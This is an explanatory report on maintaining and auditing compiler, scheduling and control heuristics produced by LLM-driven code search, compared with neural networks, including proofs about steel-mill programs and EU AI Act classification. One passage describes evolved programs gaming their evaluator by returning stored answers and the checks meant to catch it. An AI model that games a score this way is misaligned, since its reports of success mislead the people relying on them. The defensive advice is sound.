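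Retuning uses an automatic tuner like Magellan's to adjust a rule's constants without changing its logic. Engineers need an evaluator, current example programs and a range for each constant, but no language model. In the search for AI-PROPELLER, the code-layout rule, Mamatha Ananda and colleagues ran 1,200 tuning trials in 2.7 days. At that rate, 100 trials would take about five and a half hours.

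A new search can change the logic too. Engineers update the evaluator and the example programs, choose a starting program and a language model, and run the search. They then test the winner on programs that the search did not use and review its code. The new rule may share few lines with the old one, in which case the reviewers have to review it from scratch.

Engineers retrain the network on current programs, then test the new weights and build them into the compiler. Nobody can usefully review the weights line by line, so engineers rely more heavily on the tests.

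| Update | What engineers need | Time or effort | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand | Someone who understands the rule, and an evaluator to check the edit | Minutes for a simple edit, plus testing | The lines the engineer chooses |
| Retuning | An evaluator, current workloads, a tuner and a range for each constant | About 5.5 hours for 100 trials at AI-PROPELLER's rate | The constants |
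| Searching again | An evaluator, current workloads, a language model, a starting program and search settings | 1.5 days to a week for Magellan | Any line |
| Retraining a network | Training code, current workloads and a way to score decisions | About 20 million training steps for LLVM's newer network | Any weight |

### The inlining rule over four months

Chen and colleagues also tested the size rule without upkeep by running it unchanged on four versions of Google's search application, saved in consecutive months. It made each version 5.75–5.95% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rule did. The network, which they also left unchanged, did slightly worse.

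Four monthly versions span only about three months, but that is enough to show that the rule doesn't depend on details that change from week to week. If it had relied on quirks of one version, its advantage should have shrunk as programmers edited the application, but the results differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Much of a large program stays the same from month to month, however, so the four tests are not independent. Three months is also too short to cover many of the changes that make a rule obsolete, such as a new type of processor or a major redesign of the application.

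Inlining for size is probably also an unusually stable task, because the space a function call takes depends mostly on the processor's instruction set, which can stay the same for years. The mix of jobs in a data center can change much faster.

The test is weak evidence that code ages better than a network. The network was about two years old and still performed almost as well as the evolved rule. Chen and colleagues conclude that their rules hold up over time without continual retraining, but the network did too by the same standard. The evolved rule's small lead could come from its newer training data, or from its richer inputs and different scoring. To find out which ages better, researchers would have to produce a rule and a network at the same time and compare them for several years.

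### Short code and maintainable code

Chen and colleagues count 143 lines in the evolved size rule and 2,115 in LLVM's hand-written one, excluding comments and blank lines. They warn that compact code is not necessarily maintainable. The hand-written rule has a broader purpose, and they don't know whether an evolved rule that handled both size and speed would stay as short. Their speed rule is a separate program, so a company that used both would have to maintain two rules and two evaluators.

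Nearly 20 of the 143 lines also do nothing. They handle arguments whose types differ from what the function expects, but the rule has already rejected such calls by that point. A maintainer could spend time improving these lines without changing any of the rule's decisions.

The comments don't help much either. Four of them begin with "Crazy Idea", and none explains why the limit for single-use functions is 150 instructions rather than 100. With a hand-written rule, a maintainer can sometimes ask the author. Here the only reason for the number may be that a program containing it scored well, so the maintainer needs the evaluator and the example programs to check whether the limit still makes sense.

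### Three constants that did not carry over

Mamatha Ananda and colleagues evolved AI-PROPELLER's layout rule on 100 modules of the Clang compiler. The same rule also worked well on all of Clang (about 3,000 modules) and on LevelDB and Redis, two programs for storing data. But it needed new constants to achieve its 0.23% gain on Google Search.

The rule joins small blocks of instructions into longer sequences. One constant sets the longest sequence the rule may split to insert another. The other two set how far apart two blocks can be in memory, in either direction, before the rule ignores the connection between them.

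| Constant | Original rule | Clang | Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence to split | 0 | 213 | 53 |
| Forward distance, in bytes | 1,024 | 3,059 | 2,074 |
| Backward distance, in bytes | 680 | 1,159 | 1,423 |

An engineer could explain why all three numbers went up. The original rule arranged blocks within one function, where related blocks are close together. A rule that works across functions has to consider longer distances and be able to split a sequence to insert part of another function.

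The exact values are harder to explain. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues attribute the longer distances for Search to its huge amount of code. But its forward distance is 53, compared with 213 for Clang, which is almost certainly the smaller program. Nothing in the source suggests a reason for this difference.

An engineer could find out how much the exact values matter by testing nearby ones. If Clang ran equally fast with any limit from 150 to 250, the engineer could round 213 to 200. If the speed dropped sharply at 200, even a modest change to Clang might require retuning. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues do not report such a test.

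This code is readable, but its upkeep resembles that of a trained model. Reusing its logic for Search required fitting its numbers to new measurements.

### Does evolved code keep growing?

If engineers start every new search from the last winner, the rule could get longer each time. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) measured how programs change during a single search, including how many tokens (names, numbers and symbols) each one contains. The programs tended to get longer as the search went on, most clearly in a system called LLaMEA when it used the language model GPT-4o.

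More complex programs tended to score better on bin packing and numerical optimization, but worse on the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). Neither result shows that complexity itself caused the difference. A search usually finds better programs as it goes on, so if the code also grows, length and score will rise together even when the extra lines do nothing. The language models were GPT-4o and older ones, so newer models may behave differently.

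Van Stein and colleagues leave ways of limiting complexity to future work. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* suggests using code length or complexity as a second score if readability matters in production. There is little evidence on how well this works, though it sounds sensible. In *CodeEvolve*, Borra, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce describe a system that can score complexity and code quality alongside speed and memory use. Their improvements to the search raised the number of valid programs from about 8 in 20 to 19.5 in 20. But they did not compare searches with and without the complexity score, so it is unclear whether it made the programs simpler.

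A penalty on length can also favor dense code like FunSearch's c14. Having a language model grade programs for simplicity, as AlphaEvolve allows, might catch such cases. However, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* advises against using a language model's raw grades during a search, because they are slow and noisy, and the search quickly finds ways to exploit them. For goals that are hard to define, it recommends having an expert repeatedly choose the better of two results, then fitting a formula to those choices. Engineers could do this for maintainability by choosing which of two programs they would rather maintain.

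Some evolved changes need little upkeep. The largest gain at Salesforce was in a Java function that ran about 90 times faster on average. The main change was to replace repeated searches through a collection with a hash set, which can find an item quickly however many it holds. Java programmers know this technique well, and it remains a good idea for large inputs whatever the workload, whereas a number like 213 has no such general reason behind it.

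Engineers may still have to tidy the winning program themselves, because Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says the service is not meant for cleaning up code. Tidying it could help the next search, since Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* warns that tangled code makes improvements harder to find and recommends clear names and short explanations in the starting program.

### What to keep besides the code

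To run a search again, engineers need the rule it produced and also the evaluator, the workload data, the starting program, the search settings and the tests, each of which can go out of date.

The evaluator often takes the most work, and Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* leaves it to the customer. InfoQ (2026) points out that this suits companies that cannot share their code. But those companies also have to keep the evaluator consistent with the production system.

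The evaluator for AI-PROPELLER included specially prepared machines. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues fixed the processors at 75% of their top speed, switched off several features that make timings vary, and ran every candidate ten times. This reduced the variation between runs to 0.02–0.04%. On ordinary machines, random variation could easily have hidden a 0.23% gain.

The workload data has to be recent, with some of it held back for testing. Engineers may also need to keep two starting programs for the search, the deployed rule and a simpler one. Google Cloud advises against starting with highly optimized code because the search will struggle to improve it. But Magellan's speed search beat LLVM's hand-written rule only when it started from the best rule of an earlier search.

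Search settings include the prompt, the budget and the choice of language model. In the commercial service, the default model changed three times between June 30 and October 26, 2026. Customers can choose a different model, but the current list does not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Magellan used for most of its experiments, so they could not repeat those searches exactly. A newer model might well find a better rule, but engineers would have to review that rule as a new program.

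Tuned constants are easy to lose because they can be stored separately from the code. In Magellan's speed rule, the source code contains a default value for each constant, and the tuned values are in a separate list. An engineer who copied the function without the list would get a very different rule. For a frequently executed call outside any loop, with one constant argument, the size limit is (60 + 40) × 3 = 300 with the defaults and (200 + 68) × 10 = 2,680 with the tuned values.

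Finally, engineers need tests that catch a program getting a high score without doing the intended work. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends running the evolved function twice on the same input to check that the answers match, and confirming that the code outside the editable block has not changed. If a program finishes suspiciously fast, it may be returning stored answers instead of calculating them.

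### Technical debt

Technical debt is the future work that a quick solution creates. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning creates a lot of it. The learning code is only a small part of a real system, and most of the work is in the surrounding parts, such as data collection, configuration and monitoring. They summed up how the parts of a model depend on one another as "Changing Anything Changes Everything." For example, if one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too.

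This account predates FunSearch by eight years, but much of it applies to evolved code with fitted constants. AI-PROPELLER's three constants affect one another, so an engineer who changes one may have to retune the other two. Sculley and colleagues also warned that thresholds people set by hand for one model can become wrong when the model changes. The same can happen to an evolved rule when the workload changes, because the rule can consist largely of thresholds that suit a particular workload.

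If engineers can update a rule only by running a new search, they must do much of the same upkeep as for a learned model. They need current data, an accurate evaluator, a record of the settings and a full round of tests, as they would for retraining. They still avoid the model file and the library that runs it, but they lose the ability to fix the rule quickly by hand, which is one of the main reasons to prefer readable code.

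How much of this applies depends on the rule. In Borg's evolved function, an engineer can add a weight for memory and calculate how the ranking will change. With c14, nobody knows which edit would produce a given change in packing, so the realistic options are to run a new search or replace the rule.

The bin-packing rule that Herrmann and Pallez wrote is easy to maintain, at least for uniformly distributed item sizes. Its upper threshold depends only on the smallest item size, so if that size rises from 20 to 30, an engineer changes the threshold from 21 to 31. The engineer doesn't need a search or a tuner to find the new value because they know how the old one was derived.

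### What commercial users report

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, so most customers have had little time to maintain what it produced, and the public accounts are mostly marketing. In the launch post by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, an executive at the chemicals company BASF calls its evolved model of a supply network "easy to maintain", but doesn't say how BASF maintains it. The payments company Klarna praises rewrites that "no engineer would have tried". Such rewrites may perform well, but unfamiliar designs can be harder for the next engineer to change.

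Another customer, Pebble, uses AlphaEvolve to improve a model that predicts how fast graphics processors will run AI systems. Pebble hopes to keep the model up to date by running AlphaEvolve again as new hardware appears, instead of tuning the model by hand, but this is only a plan so far. The workflow recommended in Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* ends when the customer puts the winning program into production.

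The most detailed account is JetBrains' *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026). JetBrains' programming software builds an index of a project's code so that users can search it. The company tried to use AlphaEvolve to speed up the index's underlying data structure, which its engineers had already spent years optimizing. Most AlphaEvolve runs of more than 50 rounds improved the score on an artificial benchmark by 15–20%.

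JetBrains then tested five candidates in the full product, and only two were significantly faster. The best reduced indexing time by about 4.6%, from 17.4 to 16.6 seconds. Another took 17.5 seconds, no better than the original. The launch post nevertheless says JetBrains improved its product's performance by 15–20%, which is the benchmark figure.

A team that used the artificial benchmark to decide when to update its code could therefore keep replacing working code for no real gain. JetBrains describes most of the candidates as variants of the original data structure with optimizations for special cases, and future maintainers would have to understand and test each case. When JetBrains published the results in May 2026, it had not yet checked whether users would notice the difference, so it had no experience of maintaining the new code to report.

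## What an auditor can check in code and in a network

An audit is a check by someone other than the people who built the rule, such as another team, a customer or a regulator. The auditor checks whether a stated property holds, for example that no job goes to a machine without enough memory, and traces past decisions to find out why the system made them. The auditor may have neither the simulator nor the workload data that the engineers who maintain the rule usually have.

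### Four things to audit

An audit can cover the rule, the host system around it, the search or training that produced it, and the record of its use.

| What the auditor examines | Evolved code | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Read and test it; prove properties by hand if it is short, or with a solver | Test it; prove properties with a network verifier if it is small enough |
| The host system | Read and test its checks | The same |
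| The search or training | Read the evaluator, the prompts and the earlier candidates | Read the training code and the reward; test saved versions of the weights |
| The record in use | Replay logged decisions with the right version of the code | Replay them with the right version of the weights |

An auditor checks the host system the same way whether it runs an evolved heuristic or a learned policy. To confirm that Borg never puts a job on a full machine, for example, the auditor has to read Borg's filter, which runs before either kind of rule ranks the machines.

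An auditor can replay decisions about equally well with code or a network. A network with fixed weights does the same arithmetic on the same inputs, so it gives the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors or software libraries. Code that calculates with fractions can have those differences too.

Replaying a decision can fail for both code and a network if the log is incomplete. The log for FunSearch's c14 has to record the order of the bins. The network in YouTube's cache keeps learning while it runs, so an auditor would need its weights from the moment of the decision. Google already has a tool, Fauxmaster, for replaying Borg's decisions.

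### Proofs about programs that roll steel

Readable code has a clearer advantage when a property has to hold for every input. An auditor can prove such a property of a short rule by reading it, as with the limit on mismatch in Borg's function. For a longer program, the auditor needs a solver, software that searches for a counterexample and can prove that none exists.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) used one on 174 evolved programs that control a simulated steel mill. The mill thins a hot slab in up to 25 passes. Before each pass, the program decides how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It receives ten measurements and a mask, which lists the choices the mill allows at that point.

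Their audit tool first scans the source code for suspicious constructs and calculates the range of each output. It then translates the program into logic for a solver called Z3, and tests whatever it cannot translate on 207 inputs. A typical audit takes 0.05 seconds. These are the results for six of the 11 properties they checked:

| Property | Programs with a proof | Counterexample from Z3 | Left to testing | Failed in testing |
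|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes the slab thinner than the target | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the mill's thinning limit for one pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never asks for a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never waits less when the steel's grains are smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Never rolls faster when the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Never thins a thicker slab by less | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |

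To check the property about force, the tool gives Z3 two copies of the program whose inputs differ only in force. Z3 then searches for a case in which the copy with the higher force outputs the higher speed. If Z3 shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated ranges.

An auditor learns little about the programs themselves from the three safety proofs, because Z3 proves only that every choice the mask allows stays within the safety limits. The simulated mill enforces the mask before each pass, so a neural network in place of a program would have the same protection. The proofs about waiting time and speed do depend on what each program computes.

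Siboni and colleagues say their formal audit does not apply to networks, which is true of their tool because it reads Python. But a network verifier could also try to prove that speed never rises with force. The study shows that proofs about evolved code can be quick and take little computation. It did not compare the programs with a network, so it does not show how much harder such proofs would be for a network of similar ability.

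The tests also showed that 53% of the programs had not learned to adjust the rolling speed to force or temperature, as they never did so on the test inputs. An auditor could run the same test on a network.

### What the proofs missed

The highest-scoring program passed the audit with no errors but could get stuck. In one job, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, the slab still needed a reduction of 3.400015 mm, but the mask allowed at most 3.4 mm. The program makes its finishing pass only if the mask allows the whole remaining reduction, so another part of the program output a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The mill ignores reductions under 1 mm, so the slab's thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the same output until it ran out of passes.

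This program failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the range it had evolved on, while a simple hand-written controller failed to finish 2. None of the safety properties could catch the fault, because a program that does nothing never makes a slab too thin. Siboni and colleagues suggest another property that would have caught it: if at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass, the program must output at least 1 mm.

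The properties also cover the program's choices but not all the effects of those choices. On 81 more ordinary jobs, the same program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, while the hand-written controller did so four times.

The audit tool also had faults. An early version "proved" that 63 programs, including the best one, never take less off a thicker slab. When the tool could not translate a line that changed a variable, it kept the variable's old value, so it was checking a program that always output a reduction of 0. With a target of 5 mm, the best program actually takes 2.0 mm off a 7.00 mm slab but outputs a reduction of only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab. That is too small for the mill to act on, so the program could get stuck here too.

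Another check compared a fixed formula with itself, so it passed all 174 programs. After Siboni and colleagues corrected the check, the tool could prove the property for only 98. An auditor can guard against such mistakes by first trying the tool on programs written to break each property.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. Before Google accepted the new circuit, it had to pass verification that it did the same job as the old one. An auditor can't check a scheduling heuristic as completely by comparing it with the old rule, because engineers want the two to make different decisions.

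### Auditing the search

Someone auditing a search mainly wants to know whether the evaluator measured the right thing and whether the final test used data kept out of the search. The same questions apply to training a network.

An auditor who wants to check where a rule came from has to rely on saved logs, because running the search again would probably produce a different program. Only one of Siboni and colleagues' 52 search runs found the best program.

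The logs of an evolutionary search are easier to read than a series of saved weights. An auditor can find the candidate in which a strange line first appeared and see how the score changed. In the steel study, the language model also described its strategy before writing each program, but such a description is not evidence that the code follows the strategy. The best program contains a "conservative" branch that would split the last reduction into two passes. This branch never runs because the finishing pass above it already handles every such case.

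The tool's first checks also flagged a program that stored values between calls. An auditor can't reproduce one of that program's decisions without replaying the earlier ones from the same job.

### Can people review these programs?

Researchers often justify readable rules by saying that people can check them. It takes an experiment with human reviewers to find out whether people check such rules more accurately than they check a network.

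Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, wrote programs for factory scheduling with a search that uses no language model. Each program chooses among five standard rules for picking the next job. Its inputs are five numbers between 0 and 1:

- LD, how unevenly work is spread across the machines;
- AM, the share of machines that are available;
- AO, the share of operations that are available;
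- JD, how unevenly the remaining work is spread across the jobs;
- ST, how much the lengths of the remaining operations vary.

One of the programs works like this:

1. If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST is above zero, pick the job with the most work remaining.
2. Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST is above zero, pick the job with the fewest operations remaining.
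3. Otherwise, pick the job with the shortest next operation.

A reader can prove some properties from the signs of the weights alone. AO has a positive weight in the first condition, so if the program is using the first rule, raising AO while the other inputs stay the same can never make it switch to another rule.

An auditor still has to do arithmetic to predict the program's choice, because each condition compares a weighted sum with zero, much like a unit in a neural network. If all five inputs are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program uses the first rule. If ST rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133, the second is 0.307, and the program switches to the second rule. The program is easier to follow than a network mainly because it has only two such sums and its inputs have names.

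Hu and colleagues limit their programs to four levels of conditions, partly because large programs are hard to understand. On the largest problems in one standard benchmark, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules took 1.02% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.06% longer for a network that chose among the same five rules. Networks that build a whole schedule did better than the programs on the other seven problem sizes in that benchmark.

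The search produces a separate program for each scheduling problem. With the full search budget, each program takes about 22 minutes to produce, so a busy factory could generate them faster than a reviewer could read them.

Hu and colleagues illustrate "policy verification" by plotting 20,000 sampled situations on a two-dimensional map, where situations that lead to the same rule mostly form clusters. The map cannot rule out exceptions between the samples, and anyone could draw such a map for a network. Since the program has only two linear conditions, a solver could have checked a stated property exactly.

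They also asked a language model to explain the program in words. They suggest checking that such an explanation mentions only inputs that appear in the program and agrees with the sign of each weight. This check is possible because the program has named inputs and visible weights.

Neither research team tested human reviewers. Hu and colleagues call such studies "a valuable step in future work". Siboni and colleagues write that an expert can inspect each decision and change a threshold, but their evidence is their own reading of one program. They also say manual inspection does not scale, because a single search run produces dozens of candidates. Herrmann and Pallez's work on the FunSearch rules is closer to a test of human understanding, but it involved two experts and no network.

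A fair experiment would give one group of reviewers the code and another group a network that performs equally well, and let both groups run what they were given as often as they liked. The researchers would plant faults and measure how many each group found, how long it took, and how well the reviewers predicted decisions on new inputs. Reviewers who couldn't run the network would have almost nothing to work with, so the result would exaggerate the value of readable code.

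### What outsiders can check in Google's case

Google has published Borg's evolved function in full but has described the system around it only in outline. This limits what an outsider can confirm:

| Statement about the function | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| It prefers machines with plenty of room in the right proportions | Yes, from the printed formula |
| It can only rank machines able to run the job | Only the reasoning, because Borg's filter is private |
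| It beat the old rule on recent workloads | No; the old rule, the simulator and the workloads are private |
| It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources | No; Google has published only the average |
| It did better than deep reinforcement learning | No; Google has published neither the policy nor the scores |

An outsider also can't confirm that the printed function is the one in production. The white paper prints it in Python, while Borg is written in C++, so the production version is probably a translation. An auditor inside Google could compare the two in minutes because the function is short. Checking that a similar conversion hadn't changed a network's behavior would take many test inputs or a special tool.

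The steel study is much easier to audit from outside. Siboni and colleagues released the simulation environment, the search logs, the evolved programs and the analysis scripts. They also listed the exact software versions, because the scores depend on the simulator version.

To trace a placement, an independent auditor would need the filter, the other objectives in Borg's score, and a sample of logged decisions. To check the 0.7%, the auditor would need the measurements for each cell. The auditor would need the same material if the function were a network. Google could not publish all of this without revealing details of its business, but it could give the auditor confidential access.

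### Is an evolved rule an "AI system" in European law?

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, and it applies only to software that meets this definition. According to Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory introduction, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Best Fit is clearly such a rule, but one that a language model wrote and an automatic search selected may not be.

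The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) do not discuss this kind of code, but they contain support for both answers.

Several passages in the guidelines suggest that an evolved rule is an AI system. According to the guidelines, inference can take place during development, and it includes methods that learn from data how to reach an objective. A search that chooses a rule by its score on recorded workloads fits that description. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. They exclude basic data processing only if it involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of the system's life. Fixed code doesn't exempt the rule, because a system can meet the definition without adapting after release.

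Other passages in the guidelines suggest the opposite. They exclude classical heuristics, which apply predefined rules instead of learning from data, and once Borg's function is running, it only applies predefined rules. The guidelines also exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimization methods, even with "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". One example is a machine-learning model that helps allocate power and bandwidth on a satellite, a task much like assigning jobs to machines.

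The satellite model is an imperfect match for evolved heuristics. It performs about as well as established methods, but operators usually adopt an evolved rule because it performs better. Under the guidelines, many years of established use is also a sign that a system belongs in this group, and evolved heuristics are recent.

The first reading fits the recital better because of the word "solely", so an operator would be wise to plan for it. Engineers choose the evaluator and approve the result, but they do not define the rule alone. An engineer who studies an evolved rule and then writes a new one, as Herrmann and Pallez did, has a stronger case for the exception.

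Neither reading depends on whether people can understand the code. The recital's test is who defined the rule, and the satellite example would also exclude some neural networks.

Lawyers and campaigners have criticized the guidelines for this kind of ambiguity. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic behind the examples and argues that they magnify the recital's contradictions about human-defined rules. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects to the exclusion of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, arguing that the law covers it when an authority uses it to decide who receives public benefits. By this argument, a method's use matters more than its simplicity, which would also count against a general exemption for short evolved programs.

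The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what this definition means. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component but not this one.

### What the label would change in a data center

Even if an evolved scheduling rule is an AI system, it would probably carry few legal duties. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the EU AI Act. The main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some that help run critical digital infrastructure.

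The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

- it is meant to be a safety component;
- it is for managing and operating critical infrastructure;
- the organization using it has official status as a "critical entity".

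The draft guidelines count an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data center as high-risk, but not one that optimizes a network or predicts its load. Borg's function looks much more like the second kind. According to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The July amendment supports the same conclusion. Under it, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A neural network that only ranked machines would be treated the same way as the evolved formula.

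Cooling is a harder case because a failure could damage equipment or start a fire. The draft treats a system that optimizes an electricity grid as outside the high-risk group when other systems handle the core safety functions. By analogy, a cooling controller would probably be outside it too if an independent system enforced temperature limits. A controller responsible for preventing dangerous overheating could well be high-risk, so the classification again depends more on the host system than on the kind of rule.

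If an evolved rule did count as high-risk, the data standards that apply could depend on how engineers produced it. The amended Act sets quality standards for training, validation and test data when developers train a model, but only for test data when they build a high-risk system without training one. An evolutionary search doesn't adjust a model's weights, so an operator could argue that only the test-data standards apply. But the recorded workloads shape an evolved rule much as training data shapes a network, so an auditor would have good reason to examine them anyway.

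The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems start on December 2, 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The summary doesn't cover whether a new search counts as a significant change. A search that replaces every line of a rule looks more like a new design than retuning three constants does, so an operator of a high-risk system should get legal advice before running one.
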